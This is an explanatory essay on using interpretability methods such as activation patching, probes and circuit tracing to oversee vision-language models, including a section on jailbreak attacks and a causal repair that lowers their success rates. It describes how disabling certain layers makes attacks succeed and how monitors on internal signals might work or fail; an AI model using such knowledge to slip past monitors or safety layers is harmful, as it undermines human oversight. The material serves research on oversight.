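# Whether knowing where vision-language models use knowledge can help to oversee them

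## How vision-language models answer questions and how their working parts are located

A vision-language model (VLM) takes images and text as input and produces text. People use VLMs to describe photographs, read scanned documents and answer questions about pictures. Some papers call them multimodal large language models. To answer a question, a VLM can draw on the image or on stored knowledge, meaning facts stored in its weights during training. People can rarely tell which it used from the answer alone. Researchers can now find some of the internal parts that matter in each case, and some hope this will help with oversight, which means checking a model while it runs or examining it before or after use.

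Suppose a model receives a photograph of a blue strawberry, is asked "What colour is this strawberry?" and answers "red". An overseer would want to know whether the answer came from the image or from memory. Here she can guess that it came from memory, because someone recoloured the strawberry and left nothing red in the picture. With an ordinary strawberry, the model could have correctly answered "red" without using the image at all.

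The blue strawberry comes from *Pixels Versus Priors* (2025), by Golovanevsky, Rudman and colleagues, who took pictures of everyday objects with well-known colours and changed the hue while keeping texture and shading. Three models of about 7 billion parameters named the altered colour correctly in 82% to 84% of cases, and most of their errors were close shades, such as gold for orange, so they rarely answered with the object's usual colour. They did much worse when asked what colour *most* objects of that kind are, giving the usual colour only 38% to 47% of the time with a recoloured object in view. Favouring the usual colour over the one shown can still be common in some models. *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* (2026), by Nooralahzadeh, Rohanian and colleagues, compared the final scores of the two competing colour words in ten models and found the remembered colour ahead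 in 4% of the pictures for the best model and 42% for the worst.

### From picture to answer

Most VLMs that produce text share one design. *A Survey on Mechanistic Interpretability for Multi-Modal Foundation Models* (Lin, Basu and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a vision encoder joined to a large language model by a bridge module, or adapter. The vision encoder is a network that cuts the picture of the blue strawberry into small square patches and computes a vector (a list of numbers) for each. The bridge, often no more than two layers of ordinary neural network, maps those vectors into the space in which the language model represents words. The resulting vectors are called visual tokens. LLaVA, an open model family used in much of this research, makes 576 of them from one image (Basu, Grayson and colleagues, 2024, *Understanding Information Storage and Transfer in Multi-modal Large Language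 Models*). The newer Qwen3-VL family compresses each two-by-two block of patch vectors into a single token, according to the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025).

The question becomes a dozen or so text tokens, and the decoder, which is the language model proper, receives visual and text tokens as one sequence. The decoder is a stack of layers, around 30 in a model of 7 billion parameters. At every position in the sequence it keeps a running vector, the residual stream, and each layer adds to it:

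state after the layer = state before it + outputs of the attention heads + output of the MLP

An attention head moves information between positions. It computes a weight for each position it may read, then adds a weighted mixture of the information at those positions. An MLP (multilayer perceptron) works on one position at a time, and its units are called neurons. Because the model adds all these contributions together, a researcher can treat each head, MLP or neuron as a separate component and replace its output without editing the others.

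To produce an answer, the model uses the final-layer vector at the last token to compute a score, called a logit, for every word in its vocabulary. A standard formula turns the logits into probabilities. Any information the encoder captured about the strawberry's colour must therefore pass from the visual tokens to the last token. In most decoders, a position can receive information only from earlier positions, so when the image comes before the question, the visual tokens have the same values regardless of the question. The model must then select the information relevant to the question at the text positions.

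Salazar, Frank and colleagues (2026), in *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models*, found that visual information can reach the last token either directly from the visual tokens or through the words of the question. They gave Qwen3-VL-4B one image and overwrote the states at the question's words with states from a run on a different image, so that the visual tokens and the question's words carried different answers. The output followed the visual tokens in 97% of cases when the task was to name an object in a natural photograph, but followed the question's words in 91% when the task was to state the position of one object relative to another. Listing the permitted answers in the prompt shifted object naming partly to the route through the question's words, with hardly any change in accuracy. An overseer who has learned where to look under one prompt format may therefore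 look in the wrong place under another.

Some variants of this design complicate the search. Some older models feed the image into every layer of the language model through separate attention layers. Qwen3-VL uses a mechanism called DeepStack. *Counting Circuits* (2026) explains that it adds features from several levels of the encoder directly into the first three decoder layers. *Interpreting DeepStack-Style Vision-Language Models* (2026) examines nine released models of this type and distinguishes three independent implementations: the original, Qwen's and Granite's. Only the original adds extra, higher-resolution tokens at the later entry points. Because visual information enters these models at several depths, a researcher who swaps the visual tokens only at the language model's input leaves part of the original image in place.

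### Activation patching

Localisation means finding which components a behaviour depends on. The standard tool is activation patching, which copies internal values from one run of a model into another to see which of them change the answer; causal tracing is a form of it. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe it as three runs. With the strawberry, and with invented numbers, they would go like this:

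1. Clean run. The model receives the blue strawberry and the question, and gives "blue" a probability of 0.80. The researcher stores the output of every component.
2. Corrupted run. The model receives the same question with the ordinary red strawberry. The probability of "blue" falls to 0.10.
3. Restored run. The model receives the red strawberry again, but the researcher overwrites the output of one component, say a single attention head, with the value stored from the clean run. All later layers recompute. The probability of "blue" rises to 0.55.

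Basu and colleagues score the component by its indirect effect:

indirect effect = P(restored) − P(corrupted) = 0.55 − 0.10 = 0.45

The gap between the clean and corrupted runs is 0.70, so the head has restored 0.45 / 0.70, or 64%, of it. Many papers report this share because it allows comparison between examples with large and small gaps. A share of 0 means the patch had no effect, 1 means it fully restored the clean answer, and a negative share means it pushed the model away from the clean answer. The researcher repeats the third run for every component of interest to map how much of the gap each one restores.

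The shares on such a map need not add up to 100%. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) point out in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that a late component's stored output already reflects the clean values of everything before it. A head in a late layer can therefore score highly for passing on what an earlier head computed.

A patching result also concerns only the difference between the two inputs. In Heimersheim and Nanda's example, pairing "The Colosseum is in" with a sentence about the Louvre traces the components that handle the landmark, while pairing it with its Italian translation traces those that handle the language. The choice of pair matters most for an overseer who wants to know whether an answer came from the image or from memory. Swapping the blue strawberry for a red one doesn't settle this, because it finds the components that carry the colour in the picture. Lietzow,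 Bitterman and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Default, Prior-Override*, came closer by keeping the blue strawberry and changing the prompt from its colour "here" to the colour strawberries "usually" have. Both their paper and *When Seeing Overrides Knowing* (2025) trace the conflict between image and memory to a small set of attention heads.

Corrupting the input is harder when it includes an image. Early work on text-only models added random noise to the few tokens that named the subject of a sentence. Basu and colleagues found that adding noise to hundreds of visual tokens damaged the run so badly that patching could hardly restore it. They changed the question's words instead, replacing "this building" with "Taj Mahal" so that the model no longer needed the picture. The method of corruption can affect the results. In the text-only model GPT-2 XL, Zhang and Nanda found that the peak patching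 effect was two to five times higher with noise than with a swap of words.

The choice of score can also change which heads appear on the map. Zhang and Nanda recommend using the logit difference, which is the logit of the right answer minus that of its rival, rather than the probability. If the probabilities of "blue" and "red" sum to 1, the head in the example restores a similar share of the gap on both scores, 67% by logit difference and 64% by probability. But a weaker head that raised the probability of "blue" only from 0.10 to 0.20 would score 23% by logit difference and 14% by probability. With a fixed cut-off of 20%, it would appear only on the map that uses logit difference.

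Finally, the researcher has to decide where in the sequence to patch. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues copied states from a run on the normally coloured object into a run on the recoloured one, at intermediate layers. Replacing the whole sequence flipped 60% to 84% of answers to the usual colour. Replacing only the last token, the normal practice with text-only models, flipped 0% to 1%. In *From Local Evidence to Safety Verdicts*, Dehghan Tarzjani, Wijewardena and colleagues (2026) patched three models of 8 to 32 billion parameters as they judged whether a combination of image and prompt was safe. Patches worked at the altered word or image region in the earlier layers and at the last token in the later ones. Depth probably explains much of why last-token patches had so little effect in the colour study, because at intermediate layers the colour information has not yet reached the last token,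 where the answer forms.

### Ablation, circuits and faithfulness

Copying clean values into a corrupted run shows that a component is sufficient to restore an answer. Ablation instead tests whether the model needs the component by replacing its output with zero, an average over many inputs, or the value from a run with a different answer. Heimersheim and Nanda prefer the last, partly because zeros can put the network into a state that no real input would produce.

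The restoration and ablation tests can disagree even when neither is faulty. Suppose two heads each deliver "blue" to the last token and one is enough. Restoring either head brings the answer back, but ablating either changes nothing because the other still delivers it. If the model needs both heads, ablating one breaks the answer, but restoring only one doesn't bring it back. A researcher who runs only one kind of test will miss components in one of these cases.

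The first kind of redundancy is common and has been studied. In text-only models, backup heads become active when another head fails. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a measurement in which backup heads compensated for about 70% of the lost contribution, so the original head's role could still be detected. Salazar and colleagues observed stronger compensation in VLMs. When they blocked the last token from attending to the visual tokens, the models obtained the information through the question's words and maintained their performance. This kind of ablation shows what a model can do when part of it is disabled, which may differ from what it does normally.

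A circuit is a small set of components that together account for most of a model's performance on one task. Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025), in *Same Task, Different Circuits*, searched for circuits in three VLMs of 7 to 12 billion parameters on tasks such as counting objects and recalling facts about a landmark. Their components were attention heads and single MLP neurons, each at a particular position in the sequence. Patching every one of them separately would take too long, so they estimated each effect from gradients, ranked the components and kept the top few per cent. They then ablated everything outside the candidate circuit and measured its faithfulness, the share of the full model's performance that the circuit keeps:

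faithfulness = (D(circuit) − D(none)) / (D(full) − D(none))

Here D is the logit difference between the right answer and a rival answer, measured with only the circuit intact, with every component ablated, and with the whole model intact. If D is 6 for the full model, −4 for the fully ablated model and 4.5 for the circuit, faithfulness is 8.5 / 10, or 85%. Nikankin and colleagues accepted the smallest circuit that exceeded 80%. On average, it contained 7% of the components when the task was presented as text and 15% when it was presented as an image, and the text and image circuits had little overlap.

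An 80% faithfulness threshold is reasonable for describing how a model counts, but it is less suitable for oversight. Faithfulness is an average over prompts, so the unexplained 20% may include the unusual inputs that an overseer worries about.

### Reading internal values without changing them

A probe is a small classifier trained on a model's internal values to detect a property. To build one for the strawberry case, a researcher would run the model on many pictures, store the residual stream at some layer, label each example (for instance, by whether the object is blue or whether the answer was wrong), and train a classifier, usually a linear one, to predict the label. Once trained, the probe takes almost no compute to run.

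Researchers commonly grade a probe by its AUROC, the chance that it scores a random positive case above a random negative one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1.0 is perfect. Suppose a probe that predicts errors gives three wrong answers scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and two right answers scores of 0.5 and 0.2. The wrong answer scores higher in five of the six possible pairs of a wrong and a right answer, so the AUROC is about 0.83. AUROC measures only ranking, so it does not determine the score at which an alarm should sound or how many alarms will be false.

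A probe that reads a property accurately shows that the model's internal values correlate with that property. ICLR Blogposts' *Mechanistic Interpretability Meets Vision Language Models* warns that a model may encode a property without using it. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues trained probes a tenth of the way through the model's layers to read the colour shown in the recoloured pictures, and obtained an AUROC above 0.86. The probes did almost equally well whether the model went on to report the colour in the picture or the remembered one. The overseer in the opening case could therefore read "blue" inside a model that was about to answer "red". A causal test gives evidence about whether the model uses an internal value, because it changes that value and checks what happens to the answer.

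Dehghan Tarzjani and colleagues fitted a linear readout to the last token and found that it predicted the model's own safety verdict, including its mistakes, better than it predicted the correct label. Such a readout can show an overseer early what the model will decide, but it is little help in catching the model's misjudgements because it makes the same mistakes.

### What oversight would need

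Monitoring at run time is the most demanding use in one respect, because the monitor has only one image and one question, with no second image for comparison. It cannot use patching, which needs a pair of inputs and takes too many runs. In a model of 32 layers with ten positions to patch, the full sweep that Dehghan Tarzjani and colleagues ran on their text pairs would take 2,560 runs for a single pair. Localisation can at most identify where in the model to look. Monitoring also requires a value that can be read in one pass, evidence that this value changes with the source of the answer on unselected inputs, and a threshold with a tolerable rate of false alarms.

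An auditor who examines a model before release has time to build pairs of images and can patch and ablate at will, but she needs findings that hold across a wide range of prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that a patching result does not show how a model behaves outside the prompts tested, whereas an audit has to cover the prompts that users will send. She may also want to certify that a model does not do something, for instance that a model reading X-rays does not fill in findings from memory. She would then have to rule out backup routes as well as the main one, and repeat the work when the developer updates the weights.

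An investigation after an incident starts from a single wrong answer. If somebody kept the input, the investigator has time to construct a comparison picture, but she needs a verdict on that one case, and published results are mostly averages. They also come from successes. Salazar, Lietzow and Dehghan Tarzjani, with their colleagues, all restrict their patching analyses to examples that the model handles correctly, because without a gap between the two runs there is nothing to restore. An incident is an example that the model handled badly, so the investigator could look for a near-identical picture on which the model succeeds and patch from there, but she would then have to show that the two cases run through the same components.

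All these uses require access to the model's internal values, called white-box access. Most of the evidence comes from open models with 4 to 13 billion parameters, while the largest Qwen3-VL model has 235 billion. The developers of many widely used models do not release their weights.

Some people think overseers should watch the located components, because a causal test has tied them to the behaviour. Others would train detectors on internal signals without explaining the mechanism, provided that the detectors work on new cases. Sceptics would rely on neither, because they consider the findings too fragile for safety decisions. The disagreement is about whether a finding made in one modality, task or model holds in another, and whether a monitor built on internal signals detects what its makers claim, such as an answer drawn from memory, or only something that often accompanies it, such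 as a hard question.

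## The case for using located components in oversight

Suppose that eight attention heads determine whether a model answers from the picture or from memory. An overseer can then record eight outputs for each answer instead of hundreds of thousands of internal values. She can also test whether those heads affected a particular answer by switching them off and seeing whether the answer changes. A probe doesn't allow this test. If a probe flags the blue strawberry, it may have detected the model's reliance on memory or only the odd colour of the fruit, and she would need new pictures and new labels to find out which.

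The same reasoning applies to repair. A developer who knows that a fault depends on a few components can change only those. If the fault persists, she learns that the diagnosis was wrong or incomplete.

Researchers who locate components mostly propose using their findings for control, debugging or repair, and rarely for oversight. The idea that a monitor could watch located heads for answers drawn from memory is an inference from their results. Its strength depends on how strong the evidence is that the set of located components is small and that the answer depends on it.

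### Where LLaVA retrieves facts

Basu and colleagues made an early attempt to trace how a VLM combines a picture with stored facts. They assembled 9,700 questions and marked the words in each that refer to the image. One pairs a photograph of Christopher Nolan with a request to name a film by "this director". Patching could hardly undo the damage from adding noise to hundreds of visual tokens, so they left the picture intact and replaced the marked words in the question instead.

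With this method, the MLPs in layers 1 to 4 of LLaVA-7B had the largest effect on the answer. LLaVA's language model started out as Vicuna, a text-only model. When the researchers put the same questions to Vicuna in words alone, the effect peaked in layers 4 to 7. Patching one layer at a time was enough to produce an effect in LLaVA, but in Vicuna the researchers had to patch five adjacent layers at once. Questions that added a condition in words, such as the year of the film, involved early and middle layers together, and an effect appeared only when the patch covered at least six layers.

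Basu and colleagues conclude that a VLM retrieves facts in earlier layers than a text-only model. Some of the early effect may come from their method, because the two runs it compares differ at the replaced words, and restoring an early layer there partly puts the old words back. Dehghan Tarzjani and colleagues also found early-layer effects at whichever input positions they had changed. But Basu and colleagues' method found later layers in Vicuna, a text-only model, so the method can't be the whole explanation.

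They then tested the location by editing it. Their algorithm, MultEdit, changes one weight matrix W in a single early MLP so that the model gives a new answer. It takes the vector k that enters the matrix at the last of the referring words, and uses optimisation to find an output vector z that makes the right answer likely. It then looks for a new matrix that maps k close to z without straying far from the old one. For a single fact, the solution is

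change in W = (z − Wk)kᵀ / (kᵀk + λ)

where λ sets how strongly the method penalises large changes. For any other input k′, the matrix's output moves in proportion to kᵀk′, so inputs that have little in common with k are hardly affected.

MultEdit raised the average probability of the right answer from 0.07 to 0.82 on about 450 questions that LLaVA had answered wrongly. The probability was 0.76 on paraphrased versions, so the edit did not depend on the exact wording. Accuracy on unrelated questions fell by 1.5%. Inserting facts about obscure landmarks worked about as well, with a probability of 0.83 and a 1.4% drop in accuracy on unrelated questions. MultEdit beat two kinds of fine-tuning on every measure. Edits to early layers worked better than edits to middle or late ones, as one would expect if causal tracing had found the right place, though researchers dispute whether causal tracing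 is a good guide to where an edit will work.

Basu and colleagues also tested a located component as a monitor. In layers 16 and 17 of LLaVA, attention carries information from the referring words to the last token, and more of it flows when the answer is going to be right. They averaged this flow over the two layers to predict correctness, hoping to get a warning before the model finished its computation. The AUROC was 0.63, compared with 0.76 for the probability that the model assigned to its own answer, which is available from the model's output scores. The monitor still gives its warning earlier, halfway through the layers, but this matters little when the answer is a single word.

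### The route from image to answer

Basu and colleagues found that in LLaVA's first attention layer, the referring words drew mostly on the last 36 or so of the 576 visual tokens, whatever the picture showed. If the tokens run row by row through a 24-by-24 grid, as they normally do in LLaVA, those 36 cover the bottom row and half of the one above, where the director's face seldom appears. An overseer checking whether the model used the picture therefore might not see information leaving the part that shows the object. The researchers suggest that the last tokens hold a summary of the image, but they did not test this.

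S, Bhatt and Singh (2026) used causal tracing in *Where To Look?* and found that the visual tokens with a strong effect on a model's answer often lie outside the target region. This was also true in larger models and under several kinds of corruption. A map of influential image regions is therefore poor evidence about whether the answer depends on the right object. For example, an answer about a strawberry may still depend on the strawberry even if the influential tokens lie in an empty corner of the photograph.

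Knowing the order of the steps gives an overseer more information. In *Cross-modal Information Flow in Multimodal Large Language Models* (CVPR computer-vision conference, 2025), Zhang, Yadav and colleagues traced this order in four LLaVA models of 7 to 13 billion parameters. They used attention knockout, a form of ablation that blocks attention from one group of positions to another within a band of nine layers, and measured the relative change in the probability of the answer. A fall from 0.80 to 0.32, for example, is a change of −60%. They tested the models on six types of question about real photographs, with roughly 900 examples of each, nearly all of which the models answered correctly.

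In the 13-billion-parameter model, blocking the flow of information from the image to the question's words in about the first four layers reduced the answer's probability by around 60% on average. Blocking it around layer 10 reduced the probability by about 21% on four of the six question types and by less on the other two. The researchers then tested the image patches containing the objects the question asked about separately from the rest. The early drop came mainly from blocking the rest of the image, and the drop around layer 10 mainly from blocking the relevant objects. So the question's words first receive general information about the scene and later receive details of the relevant objects. In the middle layers, the combined information moves to the last token, and blocking that step reduced the probability by up to about 30%.

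Zhang and colleagues present their work as a contribution to transparency and model design. They claim no use in oversight, but one can infer such a use from it. If details of the relevant object reach the question's words around layer 10, then a model that answers "red" without that transfer probably hasn't used the image of the strawberry. This inference holds only if the route is stable, and it may not be. Zhang and colleagues found almost no direct flow from the image to the last token, whereas Salazar and colleagues found that object names in Qwen3-VL-4B mainly take the direct route. The wording of the questions may explain some of the difference. Three of the six question types in Zhang and colleagues' LLaVA study name the possible answers, as in "wood or metal?", which favours the route through the question's words. The only type with a slight direct flow from the image was an open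 question that named no possible answers. An overseer would have to map the route again for each model.

### Heads that decide between image and memory

The best evidence for monitoring located components comes from Lietzow and colleagues, who looked for the components that resolve conflicts between an image and the model's stored knowledge. They tested five models: Qwen2.5-VL with 3 and 7 billion parameters, LLaVA-NeXT with 7 billion, and PaliGemma with 3 and 10 billion. They used 467 of the recoloured pictures made by Golovanevsky and colleagues, each paired with a question about the object's colour "here" and another about its colour "usually".

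When asked for the colour in the picture, the models named it correctly 86% to 96% of the time. When asked for a recoloured object's usual colour, they were right only 18% to 56% of the time, mostly because they reported the colour they saw. Lietzow and colleagues kept only the pictures on which a model answered both questions correctly, between 73 and 212 for each model. The model answers "blue" to one prompt and "red" to the other about the same picture, so any internal difference that changes the answer must be related to the choice between the two colours.

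They copied values between the two runs in both directions, always at the last token, at three levels of detail. The coarsest patch, which replaced the whole residual stream after a layer, showed that the choice takes shape over 7 to 16 layers in the second half of the network. Copying image information into the memory run flipped half of the answers 3 to 19 layers earlier than copying memory information into the image run did. They interpret this to mean that the model prepares an answer from the picture by default and needs an additional, later step to answer from memory.

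The finer patches replaced the output of a single attention head or a single MLP. The researchers scored each head by how much of the gap in logit difference it restored in each direction, then selected those more than two standard deviations from the average on a scale combining the two scores. These made up 2.5% to 4.8% of all heads. The percentage on its own is weak evidence that the mechanism is small, because the same cut-off would select about 4.6% of values from any normal distribution. The selected heads also include a "suppressing" group, which works against the copied answer and mattered little. The "promoting" heads, which carry the copied answer in both directions, make up only 1.6% to 3.8% of all heads.

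Lietzow and colleagues showed by ablation that these few heads matter. They set the outputs of all the promoting heads to zero at the last token and counted how many answers switched to the rival colour.

| Model | Pictures kept | Promoting heads | Memory-based answers flipped | Image-based answers flipped | Memory-based answers flipped by the strongest single head |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL 3B | 73 | 9 of 576 | 84.9% | 1.4% | 41.1% |
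| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 212 | 21 of 784 | 68.4% | 2.4% | 9.4% |
| LLaVA-NeXT 7B | 80 | 24 of 1,024 | 75.0% | 7.5% | 26.2% |
| PaliGemma 3B | 121 | 8 of 208 | 95.9% | 0.8% | 58.7% |
| PaliGemma 10B | 177 | 12 of 672 | 88.7% | 1.7% | 18.1% |

Without these heads, the models mostly lose the ability to answer "red" when asked about strawberries in general, but still answer "blue" when asked about the one in the picture. If the ablation had simply damaged the models, both kinds of answer should have been affected. Ablating the suppressing heads flipped at most 19.2% of the memory-based answers, and no more than 6.2% in four of the five models. Ablating MLPs had weaker effects in the same direction. These effects came closest to those of the heads in the smaller Qwen model, where ablating three MLP layers flipped 74% of memory-based answers. The researchers think MLPs strengthen the remembered answer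 after the heads have selected it.

The last column of the table matters for designing a monitor. In the 3-billion-parameter PaliGemma, one head in layer 15 alone flips more than half of the memory-based answers, so watching that head would be informative. In the 7-billion-parameter Qwen, no single head was enough to flip 85.5% of the answers that the whole group flipped, so an overseer would have to combine the readings of 21 heads.

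The located heads do two jobs. Those that Lietzow and colleagues call writing heads sit in late layers and add the answer to the residual stream. The researchers converted the difference between each head's outputs in the two runs into vocabulary scores. The colour in the picture was among the 20 highest-scoring words in over 80% of examples for writing heads, but almost never for most of the others. The others are routing heads, which influence where information comes from without naming a colour. In the Qwen and LLaVA models, the located heads moved an average of 19 to 24 percentage points of their attention away from the image when the prompt asked for the usual colour. In PaliGemma, they attended to the image under both prompts but extracted different information from it.

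The located heads could be used in a run-time monitor, though Lietzow and colleagues don't propose one. They call the heads "principled targets for controlling when a VLM follows what it sees". In Qwen or LLaVA, a monitor could record what share of these heads' attention falls on the image, which takes a single pass and no comparison picture. If a doctor asks what an X-ray shows and the share is low, the monitor raises an alarm. In PaliGemma, the share would be nearly the same whether or not the model was following the image, so the overseer would have to train a classifier on the heads' outputs instead. Even for Qwen, the rate of false alarms would depend on how much the shares for individual answers overlap between the two cases, and the published averages don't show this.

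A larger difficulty is that the two runs use different prompts. The heads may respond to the word "usually", which an overseer can read in the prompt without access to the model's internals. She worries about cases where the prompt asks about the picture but the model answers from memory, and Lietzow and colleagues excluded these by keeping only correct answers. They acknowledge that part of the asymmetry may reflect how the model handles the two prompts, and suggest an experiment that varies prompt and image independently. They also repeated the search with a fixed prompt and two versions of the image, and 61% of the heads found this way had been in the original set. Ablating the promoting heads from this second search flipped between 1.8% and 40.6% of image-based answers. The highest figure came from the 3-billion-parameter Qwen, where only 1.4% of memory-based answers flipped, the reverse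 of the main result. So some image-based answers also depend on a small set of heads, and an overseer who watched only the heads from the first search would miss part of that set.

The heads are at least not specific to colour. Lietzow and colleagues repeated the procedure on 42 pictures from WHOOPS!, a collection of images that defy common sense, such as a snowplough clearing sand. The prompts asked, for example, what the machine clears in the picture or in general, and the answers could be any word. The procedure again found between 83% and 100% of the original promoting heads. Ablating the heads found on the new pictures flipped 38% to 59% of memory-based answers and 4% to 14% of image-based ones. These figures are rough because each model had only 17 to 33 usable pictures, and for LLaVA-NeXT the difference was not statistically significant. The effect is also clearly smaller than with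 colours, and a sizeable share of memory-based answers did not change when the heads were ablated. The researchers warn that models above 10 billion parameters may resolve the conflict between memory and image in another way.

*CRAFT* (Zhu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) studied medical VLMs in which a single misleading sentence can override a correct diagnosis from the image. This is closer to the problem an overseer faces than a prompt that openly tells the model to ignore the image. Removing a small set of attention heads, called arbitration heads, sharply reduced the models' tendency to follow the misleading text, with negligible loss on ordinary inputs. Removing another small set, called brake heads, made the models abstain again when the visual evidence was too poor for a diagnosis. The two sets have no heads in common, so a hospital that wanted to watch for both failures would need to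 monitor both sets.

*Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that only a handful of attention heads carry nearly the whole causal effect when a model locates or classifies objects, and that each task relies on a different subset. The important layers were early to middle ones in LLaVA and middle to late ones in InternVL, another open model family. The patching experiments used 50 images. Monitoring a small set of heads takes little compute, but an overseer who wants to cover many behaviours in many models has to find many such sets.

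### Tracing a single answer

Patching needs a pair of inputs and usually starts from answers that the model gets right, which makes it awkward for investigating an incident. Circuit tracing starts from one input and one answer, whether the answer is right or wrong. *Circuit Tracing in Vision–Language Models* (Yang, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) adapted the method from text-only models to Gemma-3-4B, an open Google model with 4 billion parameters.

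The method begins by replacing each MLP with a transcoder. A neuron in an MLP often responds to several unrelated things, so its activity is hard to interpret. A transcoder is a wider network that receives the same input as the MLP and learns to reproduce its output through a large number of units called features, here about 160,000 per layer, of which at most 48 can be active at once. The restriction encourages each feature to stand for one recognisable thing, such as the planet Mars. The imitation is imperfect, and the researchers keep track of the remainder:

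error = output of the MLP − output of the transcoder

They then build an attribution graph for the input. Its nodes are the active features, the input tokens, the error terms and the words the model might output. An edge from one feature to another has the value

contribution = activity of the source × weight of its connection to the target

The researchers calculate the weights by holding the attention patterns and the other nonlinear steps fixed at their values for this input. Everything else is then linear, so the contributions arriving at a node add up exactly to its input. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the word "5" receives 3 units from a feature for hands, 1 from a feature for numbers and 2 from error terms. An investigator would know where two thirds of the support for "5" came from, and that the remaining third is unexplained.

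Yang and colleagues applied this to a picture of a hand with six fingers. The model answered that there were five. The graph contained a direct path from the image to a feature that combines the look of a hand with the number five, and from there to the output "5". They found no feature for six or for six objects, although in another task they had found features that respond to groups of three. The logit for "6" was no higher than those for unrelated digits such as 7 or 1. The model seems to have recognised a hand and supplied the usual number of fingers, the same kind of mistake as calling a blue strawberry red.

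The graph did not establish why the sixth finger had no effect. In their main discussion, Yang and colleagues attribute the mistake both to an encoder that emphasises "hand" in general and to competition inside the language model, where stronger features overshadow counting. In their supplement, they favour the explanation that the encoder represented the extra finger too weakly, but say the language model may have ignored it. An investigator would need to know which, since improving the encoder won't help if its output already contained the information. A probe trained on the visual tokens to predict the number of fingers could help decide between the two explanations.

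Yang and colleagues offer their circuits as a tool for debugging hallucinations, which seems a fair description when investigating a single incident. Using them routinely would take a lot of computing and human work. Training the transcoders took about 60 hours on eight Nvidia H100 processors. One graph takes 20 minutes on a single H100, and collecting example images for its roughly 1,000 features takes another 20 hours of processor time. People then look through the examples, decide what each feature stands for and merge similar features into the final circuit. Two annotators might draw different circuits from the same graph, and the researchers say the human effort makes quantitative evaluation difficult.

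They checked their circuits by intervention. In one test, they suppressed the features for Mars while the model looked at a picture of Mars and switched on features for Earth that they had found in another circuit. The output changed to match Earth. They ran all such tests on the replacement model, which has transcoders in place of the MLPs, and judged the results by inspection. The tests therefore show that the circuits control the replacement model. They may not control the original model to the same degree, depending on how closely the transcoders imitate the MLPs. This matters when investigating an incident, because the original model is the one that made the mistake.

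Another limitation of holding attention fixed is that the graph shows what information passed through the attention heads, but not why a head attended to the image or to the text. This matters when asking whether an answer came from the image or from memory, because in Qwen and LLaVA the routing heads that Lietzow and colleagues describe work largely by changing where they attend. An investigator who suspects that a model ignored the image would need head-level patching as well as the graph.

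### Repairing unsafe pathways

In *Diagnosing and Repairing Unsafe Channels in Vision-Language Models via Causal Discovery*, Fu, Lou and colleagues (2026) went beyond locating unsafe components to repairing them. They studied jailbreaks, which are prompts or pictures designed to make a model comply with harmful requests. They switched off groups of layers in Qwen2.5-VL-7B and the 8-billion-parameter LLaVA-OneVision, and counted how often attacks succeeded. The success rate rose most when they switched off layers 12 to 14 in Qwen and 16 to 18 in LLaVA-OneVision. Within those layers, bypassing the MLPs raised the rate much more than replacing the attention heads' learned weights with uniform ones.

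Fu and colleagues describe these layers as containing the pathways behind unsafe behaviour, but their ablation suggests that the layers help the model to refuse, because attacks succeed more often when a layer is removed. A monitor should therefore raise an alarm when a layer's normal activity is missing or distorted.

For the repair, they collected the MLP outputs in the located layers while the models processed attacks and while they processed harmless inputs. They kept the eighth of the tokens that an attribution score marked as most relevant, and looked for directions u in which attacks vary much more than harmless inputs do:

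C_attack u = λ C_harmless u

Each C is a covariance matrix, which records how strongly the outputs vary in every direction, and λ is the ratio of the two variances along u. The researchers took the 256 directions with the largest ratios. The method needs no retraining. While the model runs, it removes the part of the MLP output that lies along these directions and adds back a contribution from harmless inputs. It does this separately with directions derived from image tokens and from text tokens, and blends the results.

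The repair greatly reduced the success rate of attacks. For Qwen, the rate fell from 20.0% to 6.6% on JailBreakV, a collection of jailbreak attempts in text and images, and from 36.3% to 8.7% on MM-SafetyBench, which covers 13 areas of harm. For LLaVA-OneVision, it fell from 36.5% to 9.1% on MM-SafetyBench. On JailBreakV it ended at 7.0%, but the size of the drop is uncertain because the paper gives the original rate as 45.7% in one table and 22.0% in another. The repair also worked against images with adversarial noise, which attackers compute to push the model towards a harmful answer. With only the text directions removed, attacks using such images succeeded against Qwen 46.1% of the time in one setting, compared with 4.6% for the full method.

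The models also lost some ordinary ability. Scores on MM-Vet, a test of open-ended questions about images, fell by 5.73% for Qwen and 3.16% for LLaVA-OneVision, and losses on easier tests were mostly smaller. The MM-Vet test set had only 100 questions, so these figures could easily be off by a few points. A developer might well accept this loss in a public chatbot but not in a model that reads scans.

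It is less clear how much of the gain came from knowing the location. A control that Fu and colleagues label "random" gave no protection, and attacks on Qwen in JailBreakV succeeded 22.3% of the time. The choice of what to remove therefore matters a great deal, and much more than the choice of layer. When they applied the repair to different parts of Qwen, attacks succeeded 11.5% of the time on average for the middle layers, 12.1% for the early ones and 13.8% for the late ones. In LLaVA-OneVision the figures were 21.7%, 26.8% and 23.8%. The middle layers, which the causal analysis had located, gave the best results in both models, as the argument predicts, but a developer who skipped that analysis and picked another region would have lost at most about five percentage points.

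The same directions might also be useful for monitoring, though Fu and colleagues don't test this. If the repair has to remove an unusually large part of a model's internal state, the input probably resembles an attack, and the system could alert a person instead of silently correcting the answer. Dehghan Tarzjani and colleagues provide some support for this use. A monitor never has a matched input to copy values from, but they found that in the late layers, directions estimated from other examples changed safety verdicts about as well as copied values did.

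## The case for reading internal signals without explaining the mechanism

An alarm built on the directions that Fu and colleagues located could work without anyone understanding those directions, as long as it went off during attacks and not otherwise. Some researchers think much of oversight could work this way. In their view, an overseer needs a signal that predicts trouble, and a probe can supply one without anyone explaining the circuit behind it.

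### Why two laboratories changed course

Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, which studies how a model's internal parts produce its behaviour, used to try to reverse-engineer neural networks completely. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) explain that the team has given up this goal and now works on problems with measurable results. They were disappointed by progress towards the old goal, both their own and others', and found that most existing techniques struggled with the behaviours they now care about, which involve large models, complicated environments and long written reasoning.

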